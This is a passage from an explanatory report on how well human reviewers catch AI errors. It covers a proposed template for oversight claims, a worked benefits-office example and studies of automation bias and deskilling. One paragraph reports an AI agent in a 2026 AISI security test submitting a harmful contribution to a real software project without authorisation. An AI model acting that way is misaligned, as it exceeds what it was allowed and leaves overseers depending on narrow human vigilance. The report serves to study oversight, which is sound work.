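1. Which errors the review should stop. "Mistakes" is too broad, because the same reviewer may be good at spotting a wrong date and bad at noticing a missing document.
2. Who reviews. This includes whether they have ever done the task without the AI, and whether they have other duties that pull against correcting it.
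3. What they see besides the AI's account. If the AI misread a file, its summary of the file will usually contain the same mistake. As the governance adviser Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, people who approve an agent's actions need context that doesn't come from the agent.
4. Time per case, both the minutes available and the minutes that a proper check takes.
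5. Power to stop the output, and what it costs the reviewer to use it.
6. The expected catch rate, given separately for each kind of error if reviewers find some kinds much easier than others.
7. The evidence for that rate. The entry should specify who tested the reviewers, on how many known errors and under what working conditions.

The entries for who reviews, what they see, how much time they have and what power they have to stop an output are practical versions of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The other entries state what the review should achieve and the reasons to believe it will. An organisation that doesn't know an answer should leave the entry empty rather than write something like "adequate time", which an assessor can't check against the rota.

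### A vague claim, rewritten

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI tool reads applications and any attached documents. If the tool finds that someone qualifies, the office pays. Otherwise the tool drafts a refusal letter, which a caseworker approves or rejects. The tool drafts 1,500 of these letters a month. The office's risk assessment lists wrongful refusal as a hazard and gives one mitigation: "Trained staff review all refusals."

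Before launch, specialists used the original documents to re-decide 200 cases the tool had refused. They found that 16 of the refusals (8%) were wrong. In nine, the tool had misread the applicant's income, for example by treating a single payment as a monthly wage. In five it had overlooked a document, and in two it had applied an outdated rule. The office can now try to fill in the fields.

| Field | What the office can write | What it doesn't know |
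|---|---|---|
| Which errors | Refusing people who qualify, because of misread income, an overlooked document or an outdated rule | – |
| Who reviews | Six caseworkers, of whom four used to decide claims by hand and two never have | – |
| What they see | The draft letter and the tool's summary; the original documents are in a separate system | How often caseworkers open the documents |
| Time per case | 4.8 minutes, because each caseworker has an hour a day for 12 or 13 drafts | How long a proper check takes |
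| Power to stop | They can reject any draft, but must explain each rejection in writing; approval takes one click | How often this puts them off |
| Expected catch rate | *Empty* | What share of wrong refusals they stop |
| Evidence | *Empty* | How they perform on refusals known to be wrong |

Even the entries that the office can complete show what the review leaves out. The first one covers only refusals, so nobody checks whether the tool pays people who don't qualify. Leaving those payments unchecked may be sensible, but the office should make that choice deliberately.

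The entry on what caseworkers see is more worrying. The letter and the summary are both based on the tool's reading of the file, so neither would show that the tool had misread a payslip or overlooked a document. A caseworker who reads only those two texts could recognise the outdated rules but probably little else. Outdated rules account for only 2 of the 16 errors in the sample, and more training on the rules wouldn't help with the other 14.

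The caseworkers have the power to stop a letter, but the office has made rejecting a draft more trouble than approving one. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for the override. A caseworker with a vague suspicion and less than five minutes could easily be in that position.

The expected catch rate stays empty because nobody has tested the caseworkers. However, the office can work out a ceiling from its own records, because reviewers can't correct more wrong outputs than the total number of outputs they change:

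catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error prevalence

Suppose the log shows that caseworkers reject or change 3% of drafts, which is 45 a month. If 8% of drafts are wrong, as in the sample, there are 120 wrong drafts a month. Even if all 45 changes corrected wrong drafts, the catch rate would be 37.5%, so at least 75 people a month would receive a wrongful refusal. A sample of 200 is fairly small, so the true error prevalence could be nearer 5%. The maximum catch rate would then be 60%, and at least 30 people a month would still receive a wrongful refusal. The actual catch rate could be far below either maximum, because some of the changes may have been wrongful overrides.

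The office could now replace its one sentence with this:

> Before a refusal goes out, one of six caseworkers checks the draft for misread income, overlooked documents and outdated rules. Two of the six have never decided claims by hand. Caseworkers see the draft and the AI tool's summary, and can open the original documents in a separate system. They have just under five minutes per draft, and we don't know whether that is enough. They can reject any draft but must give written reasons. We haven't tested what share of wrong refusals they stop. Our records suggest the share is below 40%, or below 60% if the tool makes fewer errors than our sample indicates.

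This version is longer and much less comfortable to sign, but it gives the person who has to accept the residual risk a decision to make.

### One success in the evidence field

A manager who dislikes leaving the evidence field empty may want to fill it with a success story, such as a caseworker stopping a wrongful refusal to a family facing eviction. Such stories are often true, and some involve much higher stakes.

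In July 2026, during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted a harmful contribution to a real software project without authorisation, and a human reviewer rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The reviewer's refusal shows that human review can stop a harmful action by an AI agent, but it is very weak evidence of how often that will happen. A reviewer who catches only one in five harmful contributions still has a 20% chance of catching the first one, and would then have a perfect record. Successes are also easier to collect than failures. When a caseworker stops a wrong refusal, colleagues may hear about it that afternoon, but when a caseworker approves one, the office may find out only if the applicant appeals. To estimate a rate, the office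 has to count the misses too, which requires cases where it already knows the right answer.

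## Checking whether reviewers defer to the AI

A reviewer defers to the AI when they accept an output that the available evidence shows is wrong. Experiments since the 1990s have found students, pilots and doctors doing this. The size of the effect varies widely, and most of the experiments can't show whether people trust machines too much or would have accepted the same wrong advice from a colleague just as readily.

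### The flight simulator experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers were taking over more of the monitoring. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

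The aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although the gauges or the map would have shown them the mistake. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they did much worse than the others on the events the aid missed, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch. An assessor who looked only at the totals would see the improvement and miss this gap. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the gap a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

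*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots also made errors of this kind, not just students, who have little at stake in a simulator. Attempts to make the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there, which is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

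In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction. Telling students that they must verify instructions didn't work either. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may make people question a system's output, but it seems to do less to help them notice problems that the system doesn't flag.

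### Why people accept a wrong answer

Reviewers defer partly because earlier correct outputs have built their trust. A clinician who has read 200 accurate AI notes will reasonably expect the next one to be accurate too, and may read it less closely. Some researchers create this trust on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammogram readers in which the AI's first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility.

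But people can follow a system without thinking very highly of it. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, below the actual 94%, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. So a reviewer may stop looking because checking no longer feels like their job.

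Reviewers also defer because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer they see. A radiologist who reads "no bleed" before opening a scan examines it somewhat differently from one who hasn't. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they first saw an explanation written by a language model.

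Checking an output also takes effort, because the reviewer has to find the evidence and think about it, while accepting the output usually takes none. Skitka wanted to know whether people who follow a wrong instruction have failed to look at the other evidence, or have looked at it and discounted it. In three further experiments, 200 students read about a computer that contradicted the gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. The text included what both sources indicated and how reliable each one was, so the students had nothing to look up.

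The bias disappeared in this form. On average the students showed no preference for the computer over the gauges, and in the aircraft story they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges. If so, putting the evidence next to the output should help more than urging reviewers to be sceptical. In the benefits office, that would mean showing the payslip beside the draft refusal.

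This remedy is limited because much of the evidence that reviewers use is less clear than a gauge reading and takes judgement to interpret. In a later experiment, doctors listened to each heart sound themselves and still often followed an AI when it was wrong.

### When correcting the AI takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort of correcting an output separately from the effort of finding the evidence. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors. Every participant could mark a figure as wrong, but a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value.

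The participants who had to supply a value marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through, as the researchers had predicted, but they also overrode fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so participants judged 68% of the suggestions correctly with the extra work and 66% without it. This small difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

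So the extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was right. The experiment suggests that requiring written reasons for each rejection lowers the benefits office's catch rate, and that a measure of overall accuracy might not show the drop. The difference matters because a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary second look at a correct one.

The experiment also tested the effect of early impressions by giving half of the participants three correct suggestions at the start and the other half three wrong ones. The two groups performed about equally on the seven tables that followed. This is some evidence against the idea that trust depends on a system's record, but three tables are a short record compared with months of daily use. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either.

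Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than the sceptics did. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. But a later experiment with doctors found no significant effect of attitudes, so recruiting reviewers for their dislike of AI would be premature.

### Trained doctors with flawed advice

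*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial run at several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT.

The trial randomised physicians into two groups. One group had access to error-free AI suggestions. For the other, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Physicians chose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the average score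 was 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

The 11.6-point gap shows that flawed advice led to worse reasoning than accurate advice did, but not how much harm the flawed advice caused, because no group worked without AI. If the physicians would have scored 80% alone, accurate advice raised scores by about 5 points and flawed advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73% alone, flawed advice did almost no harm, and the whole gap came from accurate advice improving their scores.

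The 73.3% score measures the quality of physicians' reasoning, not how often they caught the AI's errors, and half of the flawed group's cases came with accurate advice. If each case counted equally and the groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the gap on the three with errors would be about 23 points. Some physicians never saw the errors because they didn't consult the AI, so the effect on those who did consult it could be even larger.

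Patel's trial shows that a 20-hour AI literacy course didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, so a training certificate is poor evidence that a reviewer will resist a plausible error. Patel concludes that such training doesn't prevent automation bias, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because everyone had taken the course. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked on similar cases, some of them with prompts designed to reduce the bias.

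### A failing AI that few doctors noticed

An AI system may work well for months and then deteriorate, for instance because a hospital changes its equipment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a decline. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, and told them that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set its recommendations by hand, so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

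The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy was the same as the catch rate. The physicians caught about 58% of the errors, while tossing a coin would have caught about 50%.

Few of them realised that anything had changed. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported the decline unprompted, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though its accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero. Organisations may therefore be unable to rely on reviewers to report promptly that a model has deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, because they can monitor results across many patients.

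The study also tested cognitive forcing, which means making reviewers think before they accept an output. Half of the physicians had to record a classification before they saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers expected this to protect them from anchoring, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who answered first were less accurate (52.08%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (64.58%).

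Reviewers who record an answer first may still not stand by it. In the group that answered first, the physicians' initial answers didn't become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but their confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians blamed themselves rather than the AI for the growing disagreement, perhaps because of the 96% figure. A provider that advertises high accuracy could lead its customers' reviewers to do the same.

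The study was small, with 24 people in each group, and 37.5% of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, though professional experience didn't change the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it's unclear how much of the final drop came from the wrong advice alone. The mismatch probably isn't the main cause, because the first answers in that block were based on the same mismatched material and were not significantly worse than before. The result for cognitive forcing is also hard to reconcile with the Columbia finding that people defer more when they see the AI's answer first. An assessor shouldn't assume that having reviewers answer first has any particular benefit until the organisation has tested it on its own task.

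### Why experience may not correct the mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn a system's weaknesses by seeing how their cases turn out. The study recruited 223 people online who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

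In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from many people because of a meaningless label. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

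The doctors' prescribing choices had made the labels look right. A doctor who prescribed at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, the doctor would have had to compare recovery rates only among patients who had received the drug.

The second experiment used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors again gave it more often to the "highly sensitive" patients (78%, against 37% for the others). They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero, so they had accepted the label and also come to believe the drug worked.

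Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories. That defence is weaker by the end of the experiment, when the doctors had seen 60 outcomes. Reviewers in real workplaces often get much less feedback. A caseworker in the benefits office could approve wrong drafts for years and hear about very few of them.

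### Bias towards machines, or simply bad advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, much of what researchers call automation bias is not specific to automation. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also anchor on it and fail to check it.

The objection applies to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. They planned to treat a larger difference in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). But the difference would also appear if doctors trusted people just as much as the AI. The simulator result for missed events is harder to explain as misinformation, because the aid gave no message. Still, the students might have relied just as heavily on a human lookout.

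To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only whether they attribute it to an AI or to a person. They would also need a group that works without advice. Suppose that 10% of people get a case wrong on their own, 30% do so after wrong advice from a "colleague", and 36% do so after identical advice from an "AI". The bad advice then accounts for 20 points and the AI label for another 6. None of the main experiments above made the full comparison:

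| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Answers without AI | Same advice from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first simulator study | Working with and without an automated aid | Yes | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Extra work for corrections, early errors, a bonus | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Accurate and flawed advice | No | No |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Falling reliability; answering before or after the AI | In one group | No |
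| Vinas and colleagues | Patients with different AI labels | No | No |

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty followed recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. This is evidence against a general preference for machines, though following advice is only a problem when the advice is wrong. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* concludes that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice, and also raises concerns about the advice doctors give one another.

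Vinas and colleagues had earlier run almost the same experiment on members of the public, without describing the labels as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern. In Skitka's stories about the car and the power plant, students tended to follow whichever source recommended doing something, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The simulator's aid always recommended doing something, so some of the apparent deference may have been a preference for action.

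The effect of labeling suggestions as AI-generated is easier to isolate in some tasks than in others. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared how people classified quotations with no suggestions, with suggestions from a language model, and with the same suggestions plus a notice that they came from AI. But the classifications were subjective, so following a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake.

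On balance, the objection to the name is convincing. There is good evidence that wrong AI advice leads people into errors, but much less that labelling advice as AI makes it more persuasive. For a risk assessment, this distinction mainly affects the choice of remedy, because a patient given a wrong dose is in the same danger whatever led the reviewer to approve it. If the same wrong suggestion would have misled the reviewer whatever its source, warnings about over-trusting machines will achieve little, and giving reviewers independent evidence would be better.

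### Experts, and cases where deference pays

Many of these experiments tested people outside their usual work, such as students flying aircraft or doctors treating a fictional disease. A 2025 survey of studies on AI explanations found weaker automation bias among experts doing their usual tasks. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' accuracy held steady under bad AI advice, despite the effect of seeing the recommendation first. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians gave up a correct first judgement after wrong automated advice in only about 5% of cases.

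Evaluators can also easily mistake sensible agreement for bias. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their diagnosis. When the answers differed, the clinicians switched to the AI's answer 79.2% of the time, and their final answer was right in 95.9% of those cases. Professors switched less often (65.8%) than senior residents (84.0%) or junior residents (79.7%).

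A reviewer who defers to a system as accurate as that one will usually be right, but a review step exists to catch the cases where the system is wrong. The same study's published counts imply that in between 32 and 46 cases, clinicians started with the right diagnosis and the AI gave a wrong one. In 13 of these cases, or 28% to 41%, the clinicians ended up with a wrong diagnosis. The number of cases is small, but it shows how a high rate of correct deference can hide a poor defence against the AI's errors.

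### What carries over to a particular workplace

Based on these experiments, an assessor can safely reject a claim that reviewers will catch errors because they are qualified or have taken a course on AI, unless further evidence supports it. The same applies to claims that reviewers will notice when the system deteriorates, or will learn from experience where it goes wrong.

The "expected catch rate" field can't be filled in from the experiments. Copying 58% from the heart-sound study into an assessment of a benefits office, or even of a cardiology clinic, would be a mistake, because that figure was measured with a simulated AI that was wrong every time in the last block. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the cases in one group contained planted errors. In the hypothetical benefits office, 8% of the refusals are wrong. Caseworkers there could become less alert because errors are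 rare, but they have documents and colleagues to consult, which the participants in the experiments mostly lacked.

Most of the experiments asked people to accept or reject a single answer, whereas an AI scribe produces a whole note. As *Beyond Time Saved* points out, such a note can fail by leaving something out or by silently rearranging the story, and a reviewer may find that harder to notice than a wrong recommendation. The psychology is probably similar, but we can't infer the size of the effect in one task from the other.

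Laboratory studies also leave out the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's answer even without trusting it or being anchored by it. Pressure can also push doctors to disagree with the AI, for instance where a hospital investigates every missed diagnosis. An assessor should find out which pressures apply locally, since the same person might defer in one hospital and not in another.

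The benefits office can't tell from the override rate whether its caseworkers defer to the AI. It could learn more by testing them on the 16 wrongful refusals that its specialists have already found, mixed with correct refusals. Each caseworker would decide half of the cases from the original documents alone and the other half with the AI's draft and summary as well. The halves would be swapped for three of the six caseworkers. With so few caseworkers and errors the result would be rough, but it would come from the office's own caseworkers deciding the kind of cases they normally handle.

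Suppose the caseworkers stop 70% of the wrongful refusals when they work from the documents alone and 40% when they also have the AI's draft. The draft lowers the share they stop by 30 percentage points, so the office has a problem with deference. If they stop 40% either way, the draft isn't causing them to miss the other 60%, and training about automation bias won't help them find those cases.

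## Checking whether reviewers can recognise the errors

Reviewers who don't defer to the AI can still miss its errors. They may lack skill in the task, not know how this AI goes wrong, or have nothing to compare its output with. An assessor should check for each of these problems separately, because a reviewer can be highly skilled and still have no way of spotting an error.

Suppose an AI tool drafts a letter after a hospital consultation, and a senior cardiologist who wasn't in the room signs it. The letter says the patient's father died of a heart attack at 52, which the patient never said. The statement is medically plausible and fits the rest of the letter, and it might be true in another patient's letter. Without a recording or notes of the consultation, the cardiologist has no reason to query this letter rather than the other.

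When wrong outputs look exactly like correct ones, reviewers will change the same share of each. For example, a cardiologist who queries 10% of such statements in an AI's notes of a consultation will catch 10% of the invented ones and query 10% of the true ones. Access to a recording of the consultation would help the cardiologist tell them apart, but further training in cardiology wouldn't.

### Skill in the task

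*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether experience helps reviewers recognise errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group of radiologists.

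| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the very experienced radiologists correctly rated between five and six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones between two and three. Even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The lead author, Thomas Dratsch, said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

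The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so an employer could easily miss how much they differed when it was wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the percentages in the table would give the inexperienced group an overall accuracy of about 77% and the very experienced group about 80%, even though the very experienced group would handle more than twice as many of the AI's errors correctly.

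The inexperienced radiologists also gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median rating of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Given those beliefs, they had a sensible reason to follow the AI.

The design has several limits. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Only five radiologists were very experienced. A radiologist who rejected the AI's suggestion but chose another wrong category would still count as a failure. Most importantly, nobody read the mammograms without AI. Some of the 12 may have been hard to classify anyway, so the experiment can't show how many the radiologists would have got right by themselves.

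*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how well readers found cancers with and without AI. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed 14 cancers in the set. Readers found a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it.

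These readers had the skill to find most of the cancers that the AI missed. A hospital that tested them only with the AI switched on would see them find 39% of those cancers and might order more training in reading mammograms, although their main problem was deference to the AI. But they also missed 29% when they worked alone, and ending their deference would not be enough to catch those. The study was small, the share of AI errors was unusually high, and the readers always read without the AI first.

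False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases the AI marked something suspicious although the woman didn't have cancer. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the AI and 39% with it. They may have found it easier to dismiss a specific mark than to search an image the AI had left unmarked. A hospital therefore can't assume that readers who are good at rejecting the AI's false alarms will also find the cancers it misses.

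Other studies disagree about how much experience protects reviewers from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it, though each of these figures rests on 30 readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. An assessor can reasonably prefer experienced reviewers, but can't infer from their years of experience what share of errors they will catch.

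### Knowing how this AI fails

Reviewers may catch one kind of error reliably and miss another in the same document. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that measured this at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared either from a standard template or by a language model, with a doctor checking the result. They could analyse 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

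| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were doing more than clicking "approve", but they left 16 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations uncorrected. In medical notes, for example, "RA" can mean "room air" or "right atrium", and a draft with the wrong one may still read smoothly. A doctor who has just treated the child probably notices an unsupported statement more easily than a wrong expansion.

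Raters in this trial judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential, and families understood the information about equally well in both groups. But expanding an abbreviation wrongly could be dangerous in other settings, for instance if it stood for a drug.

The catch rate for both types together was 24 out of 44, or 55%. That figure may not apply to a hospital whose tool makes a different mix of errors. If nine in ten of its errors were wrong expansions, the same doctors would catch only about 33% overall.

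Someone has to find out which errors a system makes before reviewers can look for them. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information, most often in the treatment plan. Relevant information was missing from 47% of the summaries, mainly in the physical examination and the history of the complaint.

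A doctor who knows this can check every item in the plan against the record, then go through the record for examination findings that the summary leaves out, since rereading the summary won't reveal omissions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a hospital should make a new list of weak spots for its current tool instead of copying this one, and update the list when the supplier changes the model.

Individual reviewers see one case at a time, so they would struggle to compile the list of errors themselves. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

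In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they and the AI disagree. After a year, a department would have a record of where the tool fails on its own patients. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the record can only include errors that somebody noticed. In the discharge trial, such a record would have contained most of the unsupported statements and few of the wrong abbreviations, so it could have directed doctors towards the errors they were already good at catching. To find the others, staff have to compare a sample of AI drafts with the source records line by line.

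### Something to compare the output with

Reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and a well-written answer can make it easy to overlook that this evidence is missing. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which polished research summaries persuaded acute care doctors to act on fabricated findings. A doctor who looked for the underlying study could have discovered that it didn't exist.

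Finding the cited source is only part of checking an AI's answer. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes three steps for checking a medical answer. The doctor checks that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step can be as simple as following a link, but the later ones may require the doctor to read the studies and work out the answer again.

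Some outputs are harder to check against the evidence than others. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Ashoo reports a study of simulated cases in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

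Even experts who know the material can miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When its developers planted errors in the ratings, experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. If the experts had been unable to recognise the errors, they would have disagreed with about 10% of the wrong ratings too. They could clearly recognise some errors, but they missed more than half.

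The benefits office can find out which of its caseworkers' three needs are unmet. It could give them wrong refusals in three forms: with only the draft and the AI's summary, with the original documents added, and with the documents plus a short note on how the tool tends to fail. Each caseworker would need to see different cases in each form, so the office would have to find more than the 16 wrong refusals it already has.

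Suppose the caseworkers catch 10% of the errors in the first form, 55% in the second and 80% in the third. The documents then raise the catch rate by 45 percentage points, and the note raises it by another 25. The caseworkers may miss the remaining 20% because they lack skill or because they are careless. If the two who have never decided claims by hand account for most of those misses, the office has a good reason to give them practice.

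### What happens to skill when the AI does the work

The other four caseworkers used to decide claims by hand, but they may not stay good at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the work they can and leave the operator to monitor the process and take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill and a current understanding of the process. Operators get both from practice, most of which the automation has removed.

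Bainbridge also pointed out that automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the job by hand, but their successors never had that chance. An organisation could therefore test its reviewers in the year it introduces an AI system, get good results, and have a much weaker safeguard ten years later.

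There is still little direct evidence of skill loss from today's AI. The main study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using AI to detect adenomas at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after.

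The study's 19 doctors were all experienced. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had introduced AI, they decided at random which colonoscopies would use it. This meant doctors weren't choosing the easy patients for colonoscopies without AI, but it doesn't make the patients seen before and after AI was introduced comparable. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a modest change in patients' ages could affect the detection rate. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that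 included age and sex, but other changes over time could have contributed.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

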